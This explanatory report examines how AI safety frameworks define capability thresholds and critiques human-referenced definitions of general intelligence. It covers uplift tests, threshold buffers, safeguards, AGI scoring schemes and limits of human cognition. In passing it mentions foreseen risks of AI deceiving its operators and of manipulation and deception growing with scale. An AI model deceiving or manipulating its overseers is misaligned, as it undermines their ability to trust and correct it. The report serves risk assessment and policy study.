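# Human-Level Definitions of Generality and the Capability Thresholds in AI Safety Frameworks

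## What a capability threshold is and where human comparisons enter

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. These thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on how they will test, monitor and control their most advanced models. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining risk tiers based on what a model can do.

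Many thresholds are defined by comparison with people. A framework may call for stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice do what only specialists could do before, or once it can do the work of an expert. Human ability is a familiar standard, but it is limited and uneven, and a model won't necessarily become dangerous at the level where it matches a person.

Developers could in principle avoid the problem by setting limits on risk itself. Under US aviation guidance, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold. A company that releases an AI system might, for instance, accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's instructions.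 Nobody can yet estimate such figures reliably, so the paper recommends that a company first decide how much risk it will accept, then map how a model could lead to the harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. The company would base its decisions mainly on those capabilities.

That middle step remains weak. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking capabilities to it. A capability threshold is thus a stand-in for risk, whether or not it mentions people.

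### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Five steps lead from a feared harm to a safeguard: a threat model, a capability threshold, a proxy test, a decision and the safeguard itself. To illustrate all five, suppose someone with a science degree but no experience of weapons wants to make a known biological weapon.

A threat model describes a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe. In this case, the would-be attacker gets stuck at points where a specialist would not, and the AI system supplies the missing help. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds by identifying the main paths to severe harm and then working out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. METR found that the most common threat models in company policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

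The capability threshold expresses the path as a level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. This wording is from version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

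"Significantly help" refers to uplift, which is how much more a person or group can achieve with a model than with a stated baseline without it. Suppose 10 of 100 novices can plan a difficult laboratory procedure with a search engine and textbooks, and 25 of 100 can when they also have a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. This figure depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. If a company compared each model only with last year's, it might find a gain of five points every year and never a large one, even though novices would have gained the same 15 points after three years.

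Evaluators use proxy tests because testing the threshold directly would mean letting novices try to build a weapon. METR's comparison describes two common proxy tests. In an uplift trial, novices attempt a related but harmless task with and without the model. In a question test, biologists write questions about dangerous work, and evaluators compare the model's answers with those of experts. The experts' score is a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same test as the model.

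The two tests measure different things. A model could outscore experts on written questions and still not help a novice who gets stuck in the laboratory, while a model that scores well below experts could help a great deal if the novice has no expert to ask.

A model that tests just below a threshold may cross it before the next test, after further training or with better tools. Some frameworks therefore include a buffer by setting a warning level somewhat below the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists these buffers among the points on which frameworks differ, along with how often developers test and how they define their tiers of risk.

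Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so its staff must weigh the evidence as it comes in, and incentives can affect their judgment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that this was one of the company's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Under earlier versions, reaching the higher thresholds triggered such burdensome measures, up to a pause in development, that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare them reached. The new version dropped the implied promise to pause, though developers can still pause without one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the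 pace of development.

The final step is to apply safeguards. Against the attacker with the science degree, Anthropic's plan includes classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), exemptions for trusted users such as legitimate biologists, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone would need to run a copy). The company also recommends that every developer in the industry be able to make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its models.

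### Where people become the measure

Human comparisons can enter this system at four points, two of them before the chain begins.

- The definition of generality, meaning the breadth of tasks a system can do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite a common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do everything a human can do, and ask whether humans are truly general.
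- The rule on which systems a law or policy covers. Such a rule can do without people. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. People enter when a rule applies only to "general" systems and "general" means as broadly able as a human being.
- The wording of the threshold, which may name a novice whom the model helps or a researcher whom it replaces.
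- The test, which may set a model's score beside that of experts, or grade tasks by how long they take a person.

The effect of a mistake depends on where it occurs. If a poor definition of generality leaves a system outside the rules, nobody has to apply the later steps to it. If a threshold is badly worded, even a perfect test will flag systems at the wrong level of capability. A poor test can make a well-worded threshold ineffective, but it is probably the easiest of these faults to fix, since a company can replace a test without rewriting its policy.

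References to people also serve different purposes. In the weapons example, the novice is part of the threat. Many people have science degrees and very few are weapons specialists, so a model that makes the larger group capable changes the danger. An expert's score on a biology test is instead a benchmark that evaluators chose, and they need a further argument to connect it with harm.

### A strong and a weak claim

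The case against human comparisons has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that human-level definitions make thresholds trigger safeguards at the wrong time or for the wrong systems. The weak version is that "human-level" is an imperfect proxy for the abilities that matter, and that the proxy gets worse as models approach those abilities.

The weak claim, as used here, comes from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where people debate global risks among other causes. Its author objected to treating the moment when AI surpasses people at all relevant tasks as the key moment for safety, and proposed looking separately at abilities such as speeding up AI research or posing a threat of takeover. Matching people at everything may be enough for some of these abilities, but the author argued that it is essentially never necessary.

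Part of the argument rests on the idea of an ability profile, the pattern of a system's or person's strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, had already pointed out that if an AI's skills develop at different rates, then by the time it has every human skill it will be far past human level in some of them, such as arithmetic. The forum post applied this point to danger. While models are worse than people at nearly everything, they are far from being either "human-level" or "dangerous", and treating the two as the same threshold does little harm. The distinction starts to matter once models are ahead at some tasks and behind at others, because a model may then have every ability that a particular threat requires and still fail at things any adult can do.

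A model may also reach the same result as a person by different means. Chess programs beat the best grandmasters by searching through huge numbers of moves, quite possibly while the grandmasters still had better intuition. Go programs that could defeat the strongest professionals had weaknesses that intermediate players could exploit once they knew of them. In both games, anyone who waited for the program to acquire every skill behind human mastery would have been late to notice that it could beat the best players. A model's failure at a task is therefore reassuring only if the threat depends on that task.

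Conversely, the post allowed that an AI equal to one human researcher, with no other advantage, would speed up research no more than one extra colleague would. Any dramatic effect would have to come from the ways AI already differs from people, such as its breadth of knowledge or the ease of running many copies.

A serious reply is that abilities may rise together. *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that AI could cause a catastrophe without real understanding or some other aspects of intelligence. But it also predicts that long-term planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception will develop together, since all of them probably increase with the scale of a model. If this is right, a broad comparison with people provides evidence even about dangerous abilities that nobody has tested. How far it holds is an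 empirical question, and much of the weak claim depends on the answer.

The strong claim is about cause, so a threshold that came into force late does not establish it. The tests may have missed some of what the model could do, or the company may have been slow to declare a result that would cost it money, as the incentive that Williams and Freund describe would lead one to expect. Blaming the human comparison requires showing that a different measure, applied to the same model by the same people, would have given a better answer. That standard is hard to meet because so little is known about linking capabilities to levels of risk, and a threshold that doesn't mention people could fail it just as badly.

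### Missed dangers and false alarms

A threshold based on human performance can fail in two ways. A dangerous system can fall below it, which is a missed danger, or a system that adds little danger can pass it, which is a false alarm. A threshold that takes effect a year late also counts as a missed danger for that year.

A company might decide to strengthen its safeguards when its model outscores specialists on a broad biology examination. A model that does poorly on ecology and plant science would stay below that mark, so the company would release it without the stronger safeguards. Yet the same model could be an excellent guide for the attacker with the science degree through the few steps at which novices usually fail. The examination would miss this danger because the model's abilities are uneven.

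The false alarm has precedents outside biology. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* notes that chess once looked like a good proxy for reasoning, until search programs played it well without any general reasoning ability. The same blog post observes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could pass the bar exam although it lacked skills that a practising lawyer needs, including memory and reliable extended reasoning. The post attributes the pass to memorised training material. Current models are far more able, but an exam still tests only part of what a job requires. A model might outscore virologists on written questions by recalling published papers, yet give a novice little more help than a library would.

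A system can also fully have the worrying ability without needing the safeguard. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allowed for this with some capabilities the company was still investigating. By the time a model reached them, there might be evidence that the stricter standard was unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar capabilities.

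After a missed danger, a dangerous model is in use without the protections its developer had planned. A false alarm costs money, causes delay, and may lock legitimate scientists out of a useful tool. This difference is a reason to set thresholds low and keep a buffer beneath them, even though that produces more false alarms. But a company that expects an expensive response to every alarm has a motive to doubt the next one, even when the danger is real.

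## Definitions of general intelligence that take humans as the measure

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a group of 33 researchers from universities, companies and non-profits have each published a definition of AGI that compares a system with people. They chose different people and tasks for the comparison, so the same model can be close to AGI by one definition and far from it by another.

### Paid work and percentiles

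OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) approved of the definition's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works. They objected that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a system able to do a job may never get to do it for legal or social reasons.

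A model's economic value is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The skills needed for a biological attack account for a tiny share of the economy, so a model could master all of them while people still outperformed it at most paid work.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with two dimensions, generality and performance, rather than a single threshold. They classify systems as narrow or general and divide performance into five levels. For general systems, they associate each level with its own risks.

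| Level | Standard of performance | Main risks expected from a general system |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Misuse by people, tasks done incorrectly |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Misuse by people, tasks done incorrectly |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Economic disruption and lost jobs |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators |
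| Superhuman | Better than every person | Extreme risks, and a large military advantage for the first country to get there |

The comparison group changes with the task. For writing in English, it consists of literate adults fluent in English, so a model that writes better than 95 out of 100 such people is at the Expert level for that task. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. The paper leaves open which tasks should count and how many a system must pass, though it says the share would probably be very high. As of September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman but narrow.

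A percentile ranks a system against people but doesn't measure how much harm it could do. A would-be attacker with a science degree would gain a great deal from the advice of an average virologist, which is only the Competent level. In a field where even the best people achieve little, a model at the 99th percentile might add almost no danger. The scale also has no steps above the best human, so a model slightly better than every person is at the same level as one a thousand times better.

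The risks in the table also do not rise steadily with the levels. Morris and colleagues place malicious use at the lower levels, though it could cause a catastrophe. They warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety, for example if it becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning. They favour including dangerous abilities in any future AGI benchmark and suggest matching some test items to the safety levels in Anthropic's then-new policy. Such a benchmark would give some information about risk through those items, not through the percentiles.

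Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes profiling a system by its percentile in each. The percentiles are relative to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For specialist subjects, this is a much lower standard than "skilled adults". A model at the 60th percentile for medical knowledge would outscore most of the sample but might still score far below an average doctor.

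The paper acknowledges that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distance with lasers, which don't fit neatly into categories drawn from human psychology. Its sample profiles describe invented systems. There are no good tests yet for several faculties, including learning and attention.

### A score built from human ability tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to turn this definition into a percentage score, which it reports for real models.

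The theory sorts human abilities into three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and narrow abilities such as recalling a list of words at the bottom. It is based on more than a century of mental testing, in which psychologists have used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones in a standard version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six broad abilities that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch.

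Because the map comes from differences between people's scores, it omits any ability that nobody has, and it would also omit one that everyone has to the same degree.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at ten abilities and weighted each at 10%. They chose equal weights because patterns found in people may not hold for AI. For example, a person's score on a reasoning test predicts their scores on other mental tests well, but the same may not be true of a model. Their results for two OpenAI models were as follows.

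| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

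GPT-5 got full marks in two abilities and zero in long-term memory storage, which includes recalling a story two days after reading it. Both models lost points in retrieval because they made up facts.

These scores describe the models of 2025, and no later model appears to have a published score on the same battery. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues run for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

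A model earns no extra credit for ability beyond the set standard. Science is worth 2 points, and a model gets both by earning the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. In most of the speed tests, a model gets the point if it is at least as fast as an average well-educated adult. Some standards are higher, such as the 90th percentile on a test of visual and verbal patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues capped the scores because they wanted to measure what well-educated individuals can commonly do, not the combined knowledge of all of them.

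As a result, a model that knows as much virology as a leading specialist gets the same 2 points for science as a model that has mastered school physics and chemistry. Once a model reaches the ceiling in an ability, as GPT-5 had in mathematics, its total rises only when it gets better at things it does badly. Someone monitoring the total for signs of danger could see no change while the model went from school to expert biology.

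The score can also understate risk because it excludes some of what a model can do with tools. Evaluators must switch off web search when they test whether a model makes up facts, because the test is meant to measure the model's own memory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", give a false impression of generality. Examples include using search to compensate for unreliable recall and very long prompts to compensate for a lack of lasting memory. But a workaround that succeeds can still help an attacker, to whom it makes no difference whether the model remembered a fact or looked it up. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, which is closer to what an estimate of risk requires.

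### What an average hides

Suppose evaluators score two systems from 0 to 10 on ten abilities. The first gets 6 on every ability, while the second gets 10 on six abilities and 0 on the other four. Both average 6. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 6 for the first system but 0 for the second, because a single zero makes the product zero.

An evaluator cannot tell from either number which system is more dangerous. For example, a threat might require a score of at least 8 in general knowledge, in reading and writing, and in reasoning. The even system falls short on all three. The uneven system could carry out the threat if those three are among its six strong abilities. There are 210 ways to choose the six strong abilities, and 35 include all three. All 210 versions have the same average and geometric mean, so an evaluator needs the profile to know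 whether a given system is one of the 35.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticised the average for a different reason. He argued that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and that an average lets strength in one area make up for total failure in another. He replaced it with a family of means:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It puts GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%. (He starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in *A Definition of AGI*.)

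Most of the drop for GPT-5 comes from its score of zero for long-term memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero too. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of the full mark, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor a thousand times smaller would give about 8%, and a floor of 1% would give about 39%. Fourati also tried raising only the memory score, from 0 to 30%, which by his formula would lift the final measure from 24% to roughly 55%. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score below 40%.

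In support of his measure, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. Those scores are closer to 24% than to 58%, but this is weak evidence because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. His stronger argument is that if "general" means having no serious gaps, a measure of generality should penalise gaps.

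The measure would be a poor warning of dangerous capabilities, because it gives low scores to systems with uneven abilities even when their weaknesses are irrelevant to the threat.

### A definition without people

Shane Legg, who later co-wrote both of Google DeepMind's frameworks, had earlier proposed a definition with no human in it. He and Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as:

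Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
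- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment receives. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program for about one in a million.

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is its performance across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. The definition applies equally to a person, a chess program or an alien, and does not cap scores at human level.

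Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. There is no general way to rule out that a shorter program would eventually produce the same result. Researchers can only approximate the sum by testing an agent on a sample of environments, and they have to decide how to draw the sample.

The other drawback is that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine, which is like a choice of programming language. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe in one language may take 50 in another. Switching machines changes every program length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large, and each bit of difference doubles or halves an environment's weight. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable way of behaving, however foolish it looks, there is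 a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum.

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't refer to humans, but it has the same main problem as definitions that do. It combines performance across many environments into one number, so two agents with equal scores can be good at entirely different things. It also gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe. A working laboratory would take an enormously long program, so skill there would add almost nothing to the score. At least part of the trouble with using AGI scores to judge danger therefore comes from adding unlike abilities together, not from the comparison with humans.

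### The case for a human standard

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for using humans as the measure because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Without that example, researchers must choose tasks or a reference machine on some other basis, and no alternative is as widely accepted. Researchers have also spent a century studying which abilities human tests distinguish, and people outside the field can understand the results.

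"A Definition of AGI" does not present its score as a risk threshold. It defines several kinds of dangerous or strategically important AI separately from AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research and development without people. According to the paper, some of these may arrive before AGI and some after. It also recommends publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total, since a system that scored 90% with no long-term memory would still have a crippling weakness.

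The profile can be evidence about risk if the threat depends on the abilities it covers. A model that retains nothing from one week to the next could not easily run a long operation by itself, unless its developer or user supplied a substitute for memory. Burnell and colleagues caution that researchers still need to establish how weaknesses in particular faculties affect performance on practical tasks. Until they do, a low memory score is a reason to test long operations directly rather than assume the model cannot carry them out.

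The definitions cause more trouble when a law, contract or policy depends on whether a system is AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check whether competing families of definition supported the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The definitions in *Levels of AGI* and *A Definition of AGI* did not, and neither did one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and nobody else has repeated the exercise, but the disagreement follows fairly directly from what each definition measures.

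He adds that companies have a financial interest in which systems count as AGI, so he would also ask who wrote a definition, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. His argument applies to rules that use the term AGI. Researchers can study how systems behave and what risks they pose without the term, and capability thresholds that specify an ability do not need it either.

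## How limited and uneven human abilities are

Hendrycks and colleagues measured AGI against people because people are the only known example of general intelligence. But some human abilities have low limits. Psychologists have measured how many things a person can keep in mind at once, and neuroscientists have estimated how fast a person can turn information into action.

### Memory and speed

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, such as the digits of a sum in progress. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested a limit of about seven items. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2000) argued that the true limit is three to five.

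People get past the limit by grouping items. Someone who sees no pattern in the letters FBICBSIBMIRS has twelve items to remember, but someone who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS has only four. Cowan calls each group a chunk. To estimate how many chunks people can hold, he collected experiments that made new groupings difficult. In some, researchers presented more items than anyone could rehearse in the time. In others, participants had to keep repeating a single word while they took in the items. Across many kinds of test, people held about four chunks on average.

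Some researchers reject a single figure. Cowan lists seven rival views, one of which is that every task has its own limit and no general estimate exists. In later experiments reviewed in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Chen and Cowan found a limit of about three chunks when people could not rehearse silently. The limit was the same whether the lists contained single words or well-learned pairs.

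Memory is also uneven across subjects, because grouping depends on what a person already knows. A chemist may hold a molecule's formula in memory as one chunk, while a lawyer sees a string of letters and numbers.

The estimate of speed comes from Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, who put human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten bits a second therefore amounts to picking one of about a thousand equally likely options every second. Their calculations include these:

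| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

A typed character counts for only 1 bit because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Other activities in the survey had higher rates, with 39 bits per second for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is a rough order of magnitude. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times that rate.

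The figure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking.

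By the same arithmetic, a program that wrote 100 words of English a second would produce 500 bits per second, fifty times the typist's rate. So a machine whose work is no better than a person's could still do far more of it. The rate doesn't measure the quality of the work, since a mathematician may spend a year on a proof that takes ten minutes to type.

### A chimpanzee and nine students

People do not always outperform other animals either. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa tested a young chimpanzee named Ayumu, his mother Ai and nine university students. Five numerals appeared scattered across a touch screen and were then covered by white squares. The subject had to touch the squares in numerical order, which has a 1 in 120 chance of success by random guessing.

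The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and 210 milliseconds is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. The students did worse as the time got shorter, while Ayumu did about equally well at all three durations. He got roughly 79% correct at 210 milliseconds, and he clearly beat the students at both 430 and 210.

Ayumu had more practice than the students. He had spent years learning numerals and practising related tasks, and he completed ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student completed one session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched him after practice. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) describes how Cook and Wilson later trained two students to a level above his. Four trained people are a small sample, but they are enough to show that adults can reach Ayumu's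 score.

Researchers still disagree about chimpanzees' working memory in general. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) puts it at one to three items, about the level of a four- or five-year-old child. *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers involved, describes a foraging experiment in which some chimpanzees remembered at least the last four places they had searched. Ayumu's performance is therefore poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people. It more strongly suggests that a few hours of practice can change which species appears to be ahead.

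### Is human intelligence specialised?

François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, wrote in 2019 that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks, given what it already knows. He favours measuring progress against people. Goldfeder and colleagues, who quote him, share his emphasis on learning but think it is contradictory to call such a limited range general.

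They distinguish two claims about people. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, handling objects and abstract thinking. They reply that the same adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can train for any speciality. They reply that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is still far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. They argue that people find walking easy and chess hard because evolution fitted them for survival in the physical world, whereas computers mastered chess first.

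The chess example is weaker than it looks, because Carlsen's inferiority to a program concerns how well people play, and generality is about how many different things they can do at all. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, better illustrates a gap in the range of human abilities, since many animals navigate by it far better than people can.

"Superhuman adaptable intelligence", the proposed replacement for AGI, is still defined partly by comparison with people. It means a system that can learn to exceed people at anything they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they cannot do. The proposed measure is how fast the system learns, but the definition does not specify which tasks count as useful.

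Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, had argued the point publicly in December 2025, when he was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported his claim on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said that people play chess badly because they lack the memory and speed to search many possible moves, and that they seem general to themselves because they judge by the problems they can think of. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him as adding that "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine".

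Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the competence across all computable environments that Legg and Hutter's formula describes. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had produced chess, science and the Boeing 747.

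Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is stronger where risk is concerned, because an attacker also works within a deadline and a budget. Knowing what a mind could learn in unlimited time does not help predict what it will do next year. Hassabis's examples are harder to dismiss, since people built aircraft under those same limits, although they did so in large organisations, with tools and knowledge from earlier generations.

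Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the dependence on tasks explicit. He defines a system's generality as its average performance over a stated mix of tasks:

G(A) = average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from the mix μ

Here A is the system, Π is its score on a task, and B is its budget of computing power, memory, time and tools. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of office tasks and 20% of laboratory tasks. The same system averages 83% if nine tasks in ten are office work, but 27% if nine in ten are laboratory work.

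Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI, but his proof supports a weaker claim. If the definition lets a system fail 10% of tasks, the proof requires moving more than 10% of the mix onto a task that the system fails. A system well within the limit can still qualify after smaller changes.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Majumdar and Goldfeder et al. both rely on the no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, all learning algorithms have the same average error if every possible problem counts equally, so an algorithm that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

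For example, suppose a forecaster has seen the sun rise on ten days in a row and must predict the eleventh. Two eleven-day sequences fit what the forecaster has seen, one in which the sun rises again and one in which it doesn't. If all possible sequences count equally, predicting a sunrise is right half the time, as is predicting darkness or tossing a coin.

The forecaster who expects a sunrise does better in practice because the real world has regularities. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and nearly all of them have no regularities. It therefore does not rule out a system that is broadly better than people. Such a system could outperform people on every problem that arises and do worse only on problems that never arise. In Majumdar's formula, a system that beats people at every task in a set also has a higher average for every mix of those tasks.

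Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist should outperform a generalist because a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost none left for each. This argument holds when the two have similar budgets. But a system with 10,000 units of computing power spread over 100 tasks has 100 units per task, while a rival with 100 units spread over 10 tasks has only 10 per task. Tasks can also share skills, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several related tasks together can improve performance, though unrelated ones can interfere with each other.

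The theorem still implies that a claim about general ability needs a stated set of tasks. Human tasks are a sensible starting point for assessing catastrophic risk. Most of the attacks people fear would have to pass through laboratories, computer networks and companies that people designed, so an attacker would need many of the skills people use there. This is a reason to choose tasks from human life, but not to set the threshold at human performance.

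### Biases in judging other minds

The comparison can also go wrong because the evaluator overrates people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging an ability against an exaggerated idea of how people normally perform. Buckner was writing about animals in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*. Psychologists had long followed Morgan's Canon, a rule meant to stop them from reading human qualities into animals, but it did nothing to stop them from overrating people.

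He extended the criticism to AI in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, observing that critics examine the performance of artificial systems closely but rarely question how researchers choose and score the human equivalent. For instance, someone who concludes that a model cannot reason because it loses track of a dozen unrelated instructions is applying a standard that most people would fail without writing the instructions down.

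Millière and Rathkopf describe two further errors in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). The first, auxiliary oversight, is taking a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when something else caused the failure. For example, a model may get a long multiplication wrong when it must answer immediately but get it right when it can write out the steps. The second, mechanistic chauvinism, is refusing to credit a model with an ability because it uses a different method from people. They recommend examining a model's internal workings to find out whether some other factor caused a failure. They also warn that models can get the right answer for the wrong reasons, so high scores need checking too.

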